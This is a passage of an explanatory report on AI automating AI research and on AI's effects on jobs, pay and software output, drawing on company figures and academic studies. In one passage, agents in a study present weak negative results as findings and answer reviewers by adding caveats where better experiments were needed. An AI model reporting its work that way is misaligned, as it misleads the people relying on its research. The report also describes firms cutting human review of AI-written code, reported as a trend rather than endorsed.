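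Making researchers faster avoids the penalty for duplication. If the same researchers think ten times as fast and never have to wait, they do ten years' work in one. This affects how a laboratory should use its chips. In Dean's example, 1,000 chips could run either a few fast copies of a model or 440 times as many copies at a thirtieth of the speed. For research, the fast copies would achieve more whenever $\lambda$ is below about 0.56. But researchers do have to wait, usually for experiments, which reduces the gain from thinking faster.

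### Chips for experiments

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method has to try it out by training a model, which takes chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore treat research effort as a combination of two inputs:

$$R=\left(\gamma\,E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

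$E$ is the compute available for experiments and $L$ is the number of researchers, human or AI, both relative to today's levels. If costs are in balance, $\gamma$ is the share of today's research budget that goes to experiments. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. The table assumes half the budget goes to each input and the compute for experiments stays fixed.

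| How easily researchers replace experiments | Research effort with 10 times as many researchers | Research effort with 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma=2.58$ (easily) | 4.6 | 330 |
| $\sigma=1$ | 3.2 | 32 |
| $\sigma=0.5$ | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| $\sigma=0$ (not at all) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At the top of the table, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers greatly increases research effort, but in the last two rows it raises effort only slightly more than a tenfold increase would. Duplicated work would further reduce the effect on progress.

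Additional research time can probably substitute for some computing power. Researchers with more time can design their experiments more carefully, discard weak ideas and test the others on small models first. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers eventually have to test it at close to full size. Those tests become more expensive as the largest models grow.

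Whitfill and Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have used far more compute per researcher. They did, and the estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58. But when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two calculations produced the top and bottom rows of the table.

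The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio doesn't distort the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

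AI researchers also run on chips, which a laboratory may have to take away from experiments. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and its staff already have 300 worth trying. If it gives a tenth of its chips to AI researchers whose ideas are as good as the staff's, it runs only 90 experiments and gets more ideas it can't test. On this argument, a laboratory short of compute should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than the ones it has. In the example, each remaining experiment would have to be worth about 11% more to make up for the ten lost.

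The argument is too strict, even for AI that reasons only as well as people. The best 90 ideas out of 3,000 are probably better than the best 100 out of 300, if someone can recognise them before testing. AI programmers can also reduce the computing time each experiment needs. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own research, describes a test in which each new model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so real training wouldn't speed up nearly as much. But if real experiments ran even twice as fast, a laboratory could run twice as many on the same chips.

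OpenAI evidently considers AI researchers a good use of its chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote its statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, though without a starting figure. OpenAI's researchers also seem to have many other uses for chips. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its newest model, Astra, for security reasons, and the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), increased work on other models offset about 85% of that fall.

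Even with unlimited compute, research could run short of people if AI can do only some of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most that a laboratory could then achieve:

$$\overline{R}=\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

In this formula, $L$ includes only human researchers, $\alpha$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and $\sigma$, which is below 1, is the elasticity between tasks from the discussion of weak links. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 100 times what the people would achieve alone, as in the earlier ten-task example. The limit is four times if AI can do half the tasks and 10,000 times if it can do 99%.

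### What the AI companies measured in 2026

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what to study and which results to pursue.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. With eight-hour workdays, that is about one agent running day and night for each person at work. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher now uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth use more than $7,000.

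The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. AI labour may have relieved a shortage of human labour, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly, and either change could have produced the record. There is clearer evidence that agents have saved people time on technical support. Attendance fell at sessions that several teams held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined.

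Agents still do little to choose the direction of research. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text they write at OpenAI. They have become more successful at tasks of every length, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An agent that needs help once in six hours can still save a lot of time. But a person can't supervise a hundred such agents as easily as one, so the need for help limits how many copies are useful. Naam's calculation that models at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes also suggests that agents need help with longer work.

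Anthropic's figures are more dramatic. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code does work that would otherwise have waited indefinitely. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

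In March, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what it would be without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since earlier research by METR showed that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic's February risk report had used an earlier staff survey, which METR (2026) thought provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also thought the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

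Even a true fourfold gain per researcher needn't make research four times as fast. If half of the budget goes to experiments and no chips are added, the formula for research effort gives a gain of 2.3 times when $\sigma$ is 2.58, 1.6 times when it is 0.5, and no gain when it is zero. Anthropic has already met one such limit in its own engineering, where human review time became a new bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

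In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and about 30,000 agents were at work at any moment on the company's most-used internal platform. AI either led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

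The index measures AI's share of the work, not the pace of progress. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of everyone's time and now take none. If people did the remaining tasks no faster, research would speed up by a factor of only about 1.35. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because supervision takes time and experiments still need chips. OpenAI likewise expects its overall research progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code, agents and experiments.

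All these figures come from companies that sell the systems they measure. The companies chose what to count and in several cases used an AI model to judge the results. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that there is not enough evidence to forecast how automated AI research will develop, and that nearly all the existing evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

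### Research without an automatic score

The nine agents in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models could score every attempt by computer, but many research questions can't be scored that way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

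The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards.

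More time or money would probably not have saved these papers. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget and finished with hours to spare. They also had good criticism from AI reviewers, which never recommended accepting the papers in dozens of rounds of revision and found many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. This is evidence that some current failures come from poor judgement about what to do next, which a thousand copies of an agent might share.

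A study of two papers is too small to establish how often agents fail. The authors also knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same faults. They have not yet tested the newer Claude Opus 5 this way.

Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving. It examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, acting as judge and able to see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. But Anthropic had picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement. At 127 moments when the human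 had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI could therefore be useful for catching researchers' mistakes but still be a poor replacement for them.

Anthropic argues that AI research may not need much brilliant judgement. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, finding what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, agents that do this routine work could greatly speed up AI research while people choose its direction. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at a different task, deciding what would count as a good answer to a new question. That failure matters less to a company that mainly wants its next model to train more cheaply.

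### Whether faster research can sustain itself

Better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can look for still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu work out when this loop would accelerate progress without limit, assuming that an AI researcher is a perfect replacement for a human one. If researchers can easily replace experiments, the condition is that $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. The researchers added by each improvement then more than offset the growing difficulty of the problems. If experiments are hard to replace, extra copies soon run out of useful work. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If ideas did become easier to find in this way, a constant number of human researchers could produce the same acceleration.

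None of this requires the AI researchers to become cleverer. Cunningham and colleagues consider a broader loop, in which better algorithms also produce more capable models, which are better at research. They ask whether this loop could make progress accelerate without more human researchers or more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Past data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which implies that research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace. For the loop to sustain itself, each 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

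They then estimate what AI has contributed so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point would have raised their productivity by about 9%. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by a little under 50%, and progress would slow unless the company kept adding people and chips.

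This estimate could be too high. Staff probably overstate how much AI helps them, and experiments make up a large part of research, so total research effort has grown less than output per researcher. The estimate could also be too low, because the 9% is an average over more than a year and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list, but don't use, an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%.

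Even if the loop starts, it may stop quickly, because the parts of training that AI can't improve will limit further gains. If those parts make up half the cost of training, AI can at most halve that cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. They therefore think AI could improve rapidly at mathematics and programming while improving little at less self-contained work. They also cite evidence that algorithms have improved more for large training runs than for small ones, so a company may need more chips to benefit from better methods.

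### Biology and medicine

Experiments in most other sciences need more than chips. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei considers the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much progress more intelligence brings when everything else stays the same. He accepts that cells, animals and machines work at a limited speed, that some fields lack data, and that laws and human habits slow progress. But he predicts that powerful AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have done in the next 50 to 100.

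He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as ways to read or edit genes, that make many others possible. He thinks scientists could have made some of them much earlier. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took about another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. He also notes that the same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters as well as luck.

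The CRISPR example supports the idea that human-level AI could help. Many copies with a broad knowledge of biology could search old findings for neglected uses without being cleverer than the people who eventually found this one. The point about repeated discoveries is less encouraging, because if a few exceptional scientists make most of the important advances, ten times as many capable professionals might not make ten times as many advances. Amodei's prediction is about AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners, so it doesn't directly apply to AI at the level of an ordinary professional.

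Experiments would also limit how quickly one discovery could lead to the next. A study of whether a treatment extends the lives of mice takes two or three years because that is roughly how long mice live. AI could plan the next experiment minutes after the last one ended, but five mouse studies in sequence would still take at least ten years. To finish sooner, researchers would have to find an earlier sign that a treatment works, such as a chemical in the blood, and then show that the sign is reliable. A shortage of microscopes or sequencing machines is easier to fix, since a laboratory can buy more of them or run them at night.

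Clinical trials are the clearest example. Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory research and eight years of trials. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times as fast, the drug arrives after 8.4 years instead of 12. Amodei replies that trials take so long partly because many drugs have small or uncertain effects, and that a drug that works very well needs less testing. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within about a year of the start of the pandemic, but that was possible because the disease was spreading fast enough to show within months who was protected. Amodei's company accepts in *When AI builds itself* that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

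Slow trials delay each new drug more than they limit the number of new drugs. If AI found ten times as many promising compounds, companies could test them side by side, provided they could recruit ten times as many patients and doctors. After the first eight years, ten times as many drugs might reach patients each year. Until then, most new drugs would come from research that people did before the AI arrived.

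## Jobs, pay and output so far

Employers outside the laboratories have had about four years to use language models for tasks they used to pay people to do. The results are only a partial test of what human-level AI would do, because for most of that time the models could handle only short tasks, and many workplaces still make little use of them. Surveys in 2024 and 2025 found that nearly half of American workers used AI, but that figure includes people who only ask a chatbot to shorten an email. Even among programmers, who adopted AI early, use of agents is far from universal. *Agentic Much* (2026) looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted them by February 2026.

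### Fewer jobs for beginners

The best-known evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to track 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at American firms. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take on, divides them into five groups, and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

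Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no general loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

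This is a large change for a small group. Young workers in the exposed occupations made up less than 6% of the sample in 2022, so the missing jobs amount to about 1% of all jobs in the sample. This small loss isn't evidence against the view that AI's main effect is on power, because that effect doesn't depend on job losses.

Firms have mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing those they had. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before 2022, and the rate at which they did so fell at least as much as in other occupations. A firm that needs fewer junior staff can choose not to replace those who leave, but a firm worried about the economy would do the same, so slower hiring alone doesn't show that AI has replaced anyone.

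How people use AI is more informative. Anthropic separates requests in which people hand Claude a task from those in which they ask for help with one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. An increase of one standard deviation in how much people hand over tasks was associated with a fall of about 10%. Where people mostly ask for help, employment of young workers did not fall, and employment of workers aged 41 to 49 rose slightly. So AI seems to be a substitute for some workers and a complement to others, sometimes within one occupation. The age pattern also fits Patel's argument that current models lack experience on the job. Much of a beginner's knowledge comes from textbooks, which the models were also trained on.

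Other countries show a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, 8 October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. It also reports that fewer contracts are ending, and that total employment at firms that use AI intensively is no different from that at other firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises research from Britain and Denmark that is consistent with this pattern. British firms with high exposure to AI have slowed hiring, especially of juniors, while a national study in Denmark found no discernible effect on total employment.

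South Korea's central bank found that employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 94% of the loss was in industries with high exposure to AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* (2026). Employment of people in their fifties rose by 173,000 in the same industries. AI can explain only part of this shift, because South Korea has fewer young people and more older ones each year, and the count starts five months before ChatGPT was released.

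### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many jobs that a language model can help with can also be done from home. If firms that work remotely have become less willing to hire beginners, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance, a study that looks only at AI will count the effects of remote work as effects of AI.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote work predicted the decline in junior hiring equally well. A large difference between occupations on either measure (two standard deviations) was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When Lambert and Schindler analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but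 the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. The economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring started to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. Even after the release, only 3.7% of American firms said they used AI when the Census Bureau first asked in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*.

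Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that accounting for remote work barely changes the gap in their data. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and by 15 points after the adjustment. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, where remote work can't directly explain it. The two teams may disagree because they use different data and define junior workers differently, one by the seniority of the post and the other by age.

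The decline's early start is also a problem for the payroll study, but it doesn't invalidate it. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, so some of the later fall was a return to normal. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall brought it back to its pre-pandemic level in late 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Something other than a return to normal has kept the gap growing since then, and AI is a more plausible explanation for 2025 and 2026 than for 2022.

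Two other checks weaken the result more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point difference falls to 9. That correction may go too far, since AI could be doing the most harm to jobs that rely on knowledge learned at university. Data from a broader government survey are harder to dismiss. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 in the survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so 19% is probably an overestimate for the country as a whole.

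Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI in the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. The new graduates' unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either. Fairlie and Wu did find some link between unemployment in 2026 and whether a job can be done remotely.

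This is good evidence against a sudden crisis for graduates, but it doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and manages a shop instead still counts as employed. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss in more exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%. The household survey also includes few recent graduates in any one month, so it could miss a moderate effect.

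EPI's *Class of 2026* makes a weaker argument against AI as the cause. It points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. But some of them do have exposed jobs, such as clerk or receptionist, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposure made a difference in occupations with few graduates, even for workers up to age 30.

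### Pay

Employees' pay is not falling towards the cost of compute, as it would in Restrepo's model if AI could already do their whole jobs for a few dollars an hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in the growth of base pay between more and less exposed occupations at any age. Average pay can hide a fall because it rises when firms stop hiring lower-paid beginners, so they also looked separately at new employees and at people who had stayed with one firm. Starting pay for young workers had no obvious relationship with AI exposure. Pay for those who stayed grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small and not specific to the young. The payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs such as programming.

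Experienced workers' pay may even have risen. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which uses the household survey, found that hourly earnings in more exposed occupations rose by about 3% after inflation for workers aged 30 to 49, and by nearly as much for graduates. It found no clear change for workers under 30, though the margin of error was wide enough to include a gain of the same size. One would expect experienced workers' pay to rise if AI does part of their job and makes the rest more valuable.

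Remote work may also be affecting pay. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in jobs suited to remote work earn less than those in other occupations, but he found no consistent negative effect of AI exposure (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young*, 2026).

Steady pay doesn't refute Restrepo's model, which limits a wage only where AI can replace the person completely. Employers also rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so a fall in demand tends to reduce hiring first. Freelancers lack that protection. In the four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to a study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. AI can easily do the whole job for a client who wants 500 words about garden furniture, but it can seldom do everything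 an employee does. Demand for freelancers who could program machine-learning systems rose by 24% over a similar period.

### Doubling the output of programmers

Software is the best place to look for effects on output, because programmers use AI heavily and their tools record each step. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer proposes for colleagues to review and add to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

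The company just about reached its target. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But other things changed at the company during that time. To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among developers whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is an increase of 46%. More cautious methods gave estimates of 14% to 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant.

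Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and continued to rise with practice. The effect was much larger in newer projects (44%) than in those from before 2022 (12%, which could be due to chance). Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, so the models have less information to work with.

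By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool. At $75 an hour, that equals about 11 hours of a developer's time, so even the cautious estimates suggest a good return if the extra changes are useful. But the spending had grown twentyfold in nine months, while pull requests per developer had grown 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, which suggests that most of the added AI work contributed little.

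One reason is that each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to check, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which code written by AI also took 11.8% more rounds of human review. The company dealt with the extra work by checking less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI now reviews 84% of pull requests.

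This matches the prediction by Catalini and colleagues that human checking would become scarce and that firms would release unchecked work. The unchecked work has done no visible damage so far, as developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes than before. If that lasts, the need for human checking limits AI less than Catalini and colleagues expect. But undone changes are a crude measure, and faults in security or design can take years to cause trouble.

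### From code to finished software

A pull request has to go through several more stages before it becomes part of a released product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effect of AI on these later stages, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

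| Stage | Output compared with similar developers without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Sets of saved changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks because each stage needs something from people as well as the output of the stage before. Somebody has to decide which features belong in the product, check that they work together and prepare the release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy. If the two inputs start with equal weight, the weak-link formula for a stage becomes

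$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}U^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $U$ is what arrives from the stage before and $H$ is human effort, both relative to their old levels. If 17.3 times as much code arrives and human effort stays the same, output rises by 26%. Unlimited code would also raise it by only 26%. After a second stage of the same kind, the gain is down to 10%. The real figures fall more slowly than this, because agents also help with some of the later stages.

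This is the strongest evidence so far that the tasks AI can't do limit its effect, and it comes from the field in which AI is most advanced. It also supports Anthropic's warning that counts of code overstate productivity. But the number of releases may understate the gain. A team that releases a new version every month will still release 12 a year even if each contains twice as many improvements.

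Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at whether people use more software. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 on the Apple, Google and Chrome app stores, but has changed little on the software site SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase on any of the four. A larger share of new apps now fail to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them. Demirer and colleagues cite a similar result for books. A study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

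App stores are a hard test, though, because customers have limited time to spend on their phones, and a better app often just takes users from another. The data also leave out software that firms write for themselves, which could save them a good deal of money by, for example, helping a warehouse plan its deliveries.

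## Should AI systems be counted as workers?

Some companies already count AI agents alongside their staff. Press reports in January 2026 quoted Bob Sternfels, head of the consultancy McKinsey, as saying the firm had about 40,000 people and at least 20,000 agents. In July 2024, Lattice, which sells software for managing employees, announced that it would give AI "digital workers" official employee records, with goals, training and a manager. It dropped the plan within days, after heavy criticism.

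McKinsey's total counts consultants and AI agents together, although a consultant is one person with a working week and an agent might run for a minute to draw a chart or for days on a client's accounts. The number of agents shows how many McKinsey has to keep track of, but it is a poor measure of how much work the firm can do. Whether AI systems should count as workers depends on the purpose of the count, because a manager, a statistician, a tax office and a court each need a unit that resembles a worker in a different way.

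### One deployment, five counts

Suppose a research firm employs 600 people. Each writes one market report a day and costs the firm $400 a day, or $50 an hour. The firm then rents 1,000 AI agents at $1 an hour each. They run 24 hours a day in teams of four, in which one agent gathers figures, one writes and two look for mistakes. Each team takes three hours to produce a report, so together they submit 2,000 a day. The firm's staff spend two hours checking each report and accept half.

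The firm now sells 1,000 reports a day instead of 600. Its old clients pay what they paid before. New clients pay $300 for each of the extra 400 reports, which is less than it would cost to write one by hand.

| What the firm counts | Calculation for one day | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 24,000 agent-hours, at eight hours per workday | 3,000 |
| Completed tasks | 1,000 accepted reports, at one per person | 1,000 |
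| Human hours replaced | 4,800 hours of writing saved, less 4,000 hours of checking | 100 |
| Price paid | $24,000 for the agents, at $400 per person | 60 |
| Added output | $120,000 of new sales, plus $40,000 of other work by the 100 people freed, less $24,000 for the agents | 340 |

The largest answer is 50 times the smallest, although all five describe the same agents on the same day.

A firm can use AI agents' running time to work out how much computing it has to rent, and a data centre owner can use it to work out how much electricity to buy. Running time doesn't measure results, and OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is a measure of running time. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the figure doesn't show that researchers get 3.1 times as much done.

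Completed tasks are the right measure for a manager who has to promise clients a certain number of reports, as long as only accepted reports count. Including rejected reports would double the total from 1,000 to 2,000.

For jobs, the relevant count is human hours replaced, which depends heavily on how long the checks take. If each check took one hour instead of two, the agents would replace 350 people. If each took 2 hours and 24 minutes, the agents would replace nobody, because all 600 employees would be busy checking. Even then, the extra reports would add as much output as 240 more workers.

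Counting agents by the price paid for them is useful for accounts and taxes but misleading about scale. If the rent for an agent fell by half, the count would drop from 60 to 30 even though the agents did the same work. Added output is the best of the five measures for forecasting growth but the hardest to estimate, because one has to know what the firm and its staff would have done without the agents.

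### Tests on real work

For a firm to count an AI agent as a worker when planning capacity, the agent only needs to finish a given job to a standard the client accepts. Two tests measure how often agents do this.

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as preparing a price quotation for a hospital supplier. An average task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's result with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI.

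A model can score highly on this test without saving much labour. GPT-5 produced its results about 90 times as fast as a person. But a professional took 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes to check a model's version of it, and GPT-5's version was good enough only 39% of the time. If the professional checks every result and redoes the task whenever the model fails, each task takes 360 minutes on average. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore estimate that a professional with GPT-5 would work 1.12 times as fast as one without it. With the older GPT-4o, the professional would be slower than without AI.

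With the same times and a success rate of 74%, the professional would work about 1.85 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would make the professional only 3.6 times as fast, unless people stopped checking everything. The calculation somewhat understates the benefit of AI, because firms also check what people write and professionals get better at giving a model instructions. But it leaves out disastrous mistakes, which would reduce that benefit.

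The other test uses jobs that freelancers have done, mostly for paying clients. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, including animations, floor plans, sound effects and data analysis. The freelancers had spent an average of 28.9 hours on each and charged an average of $633. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. At the test's launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap ones, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2% by value.

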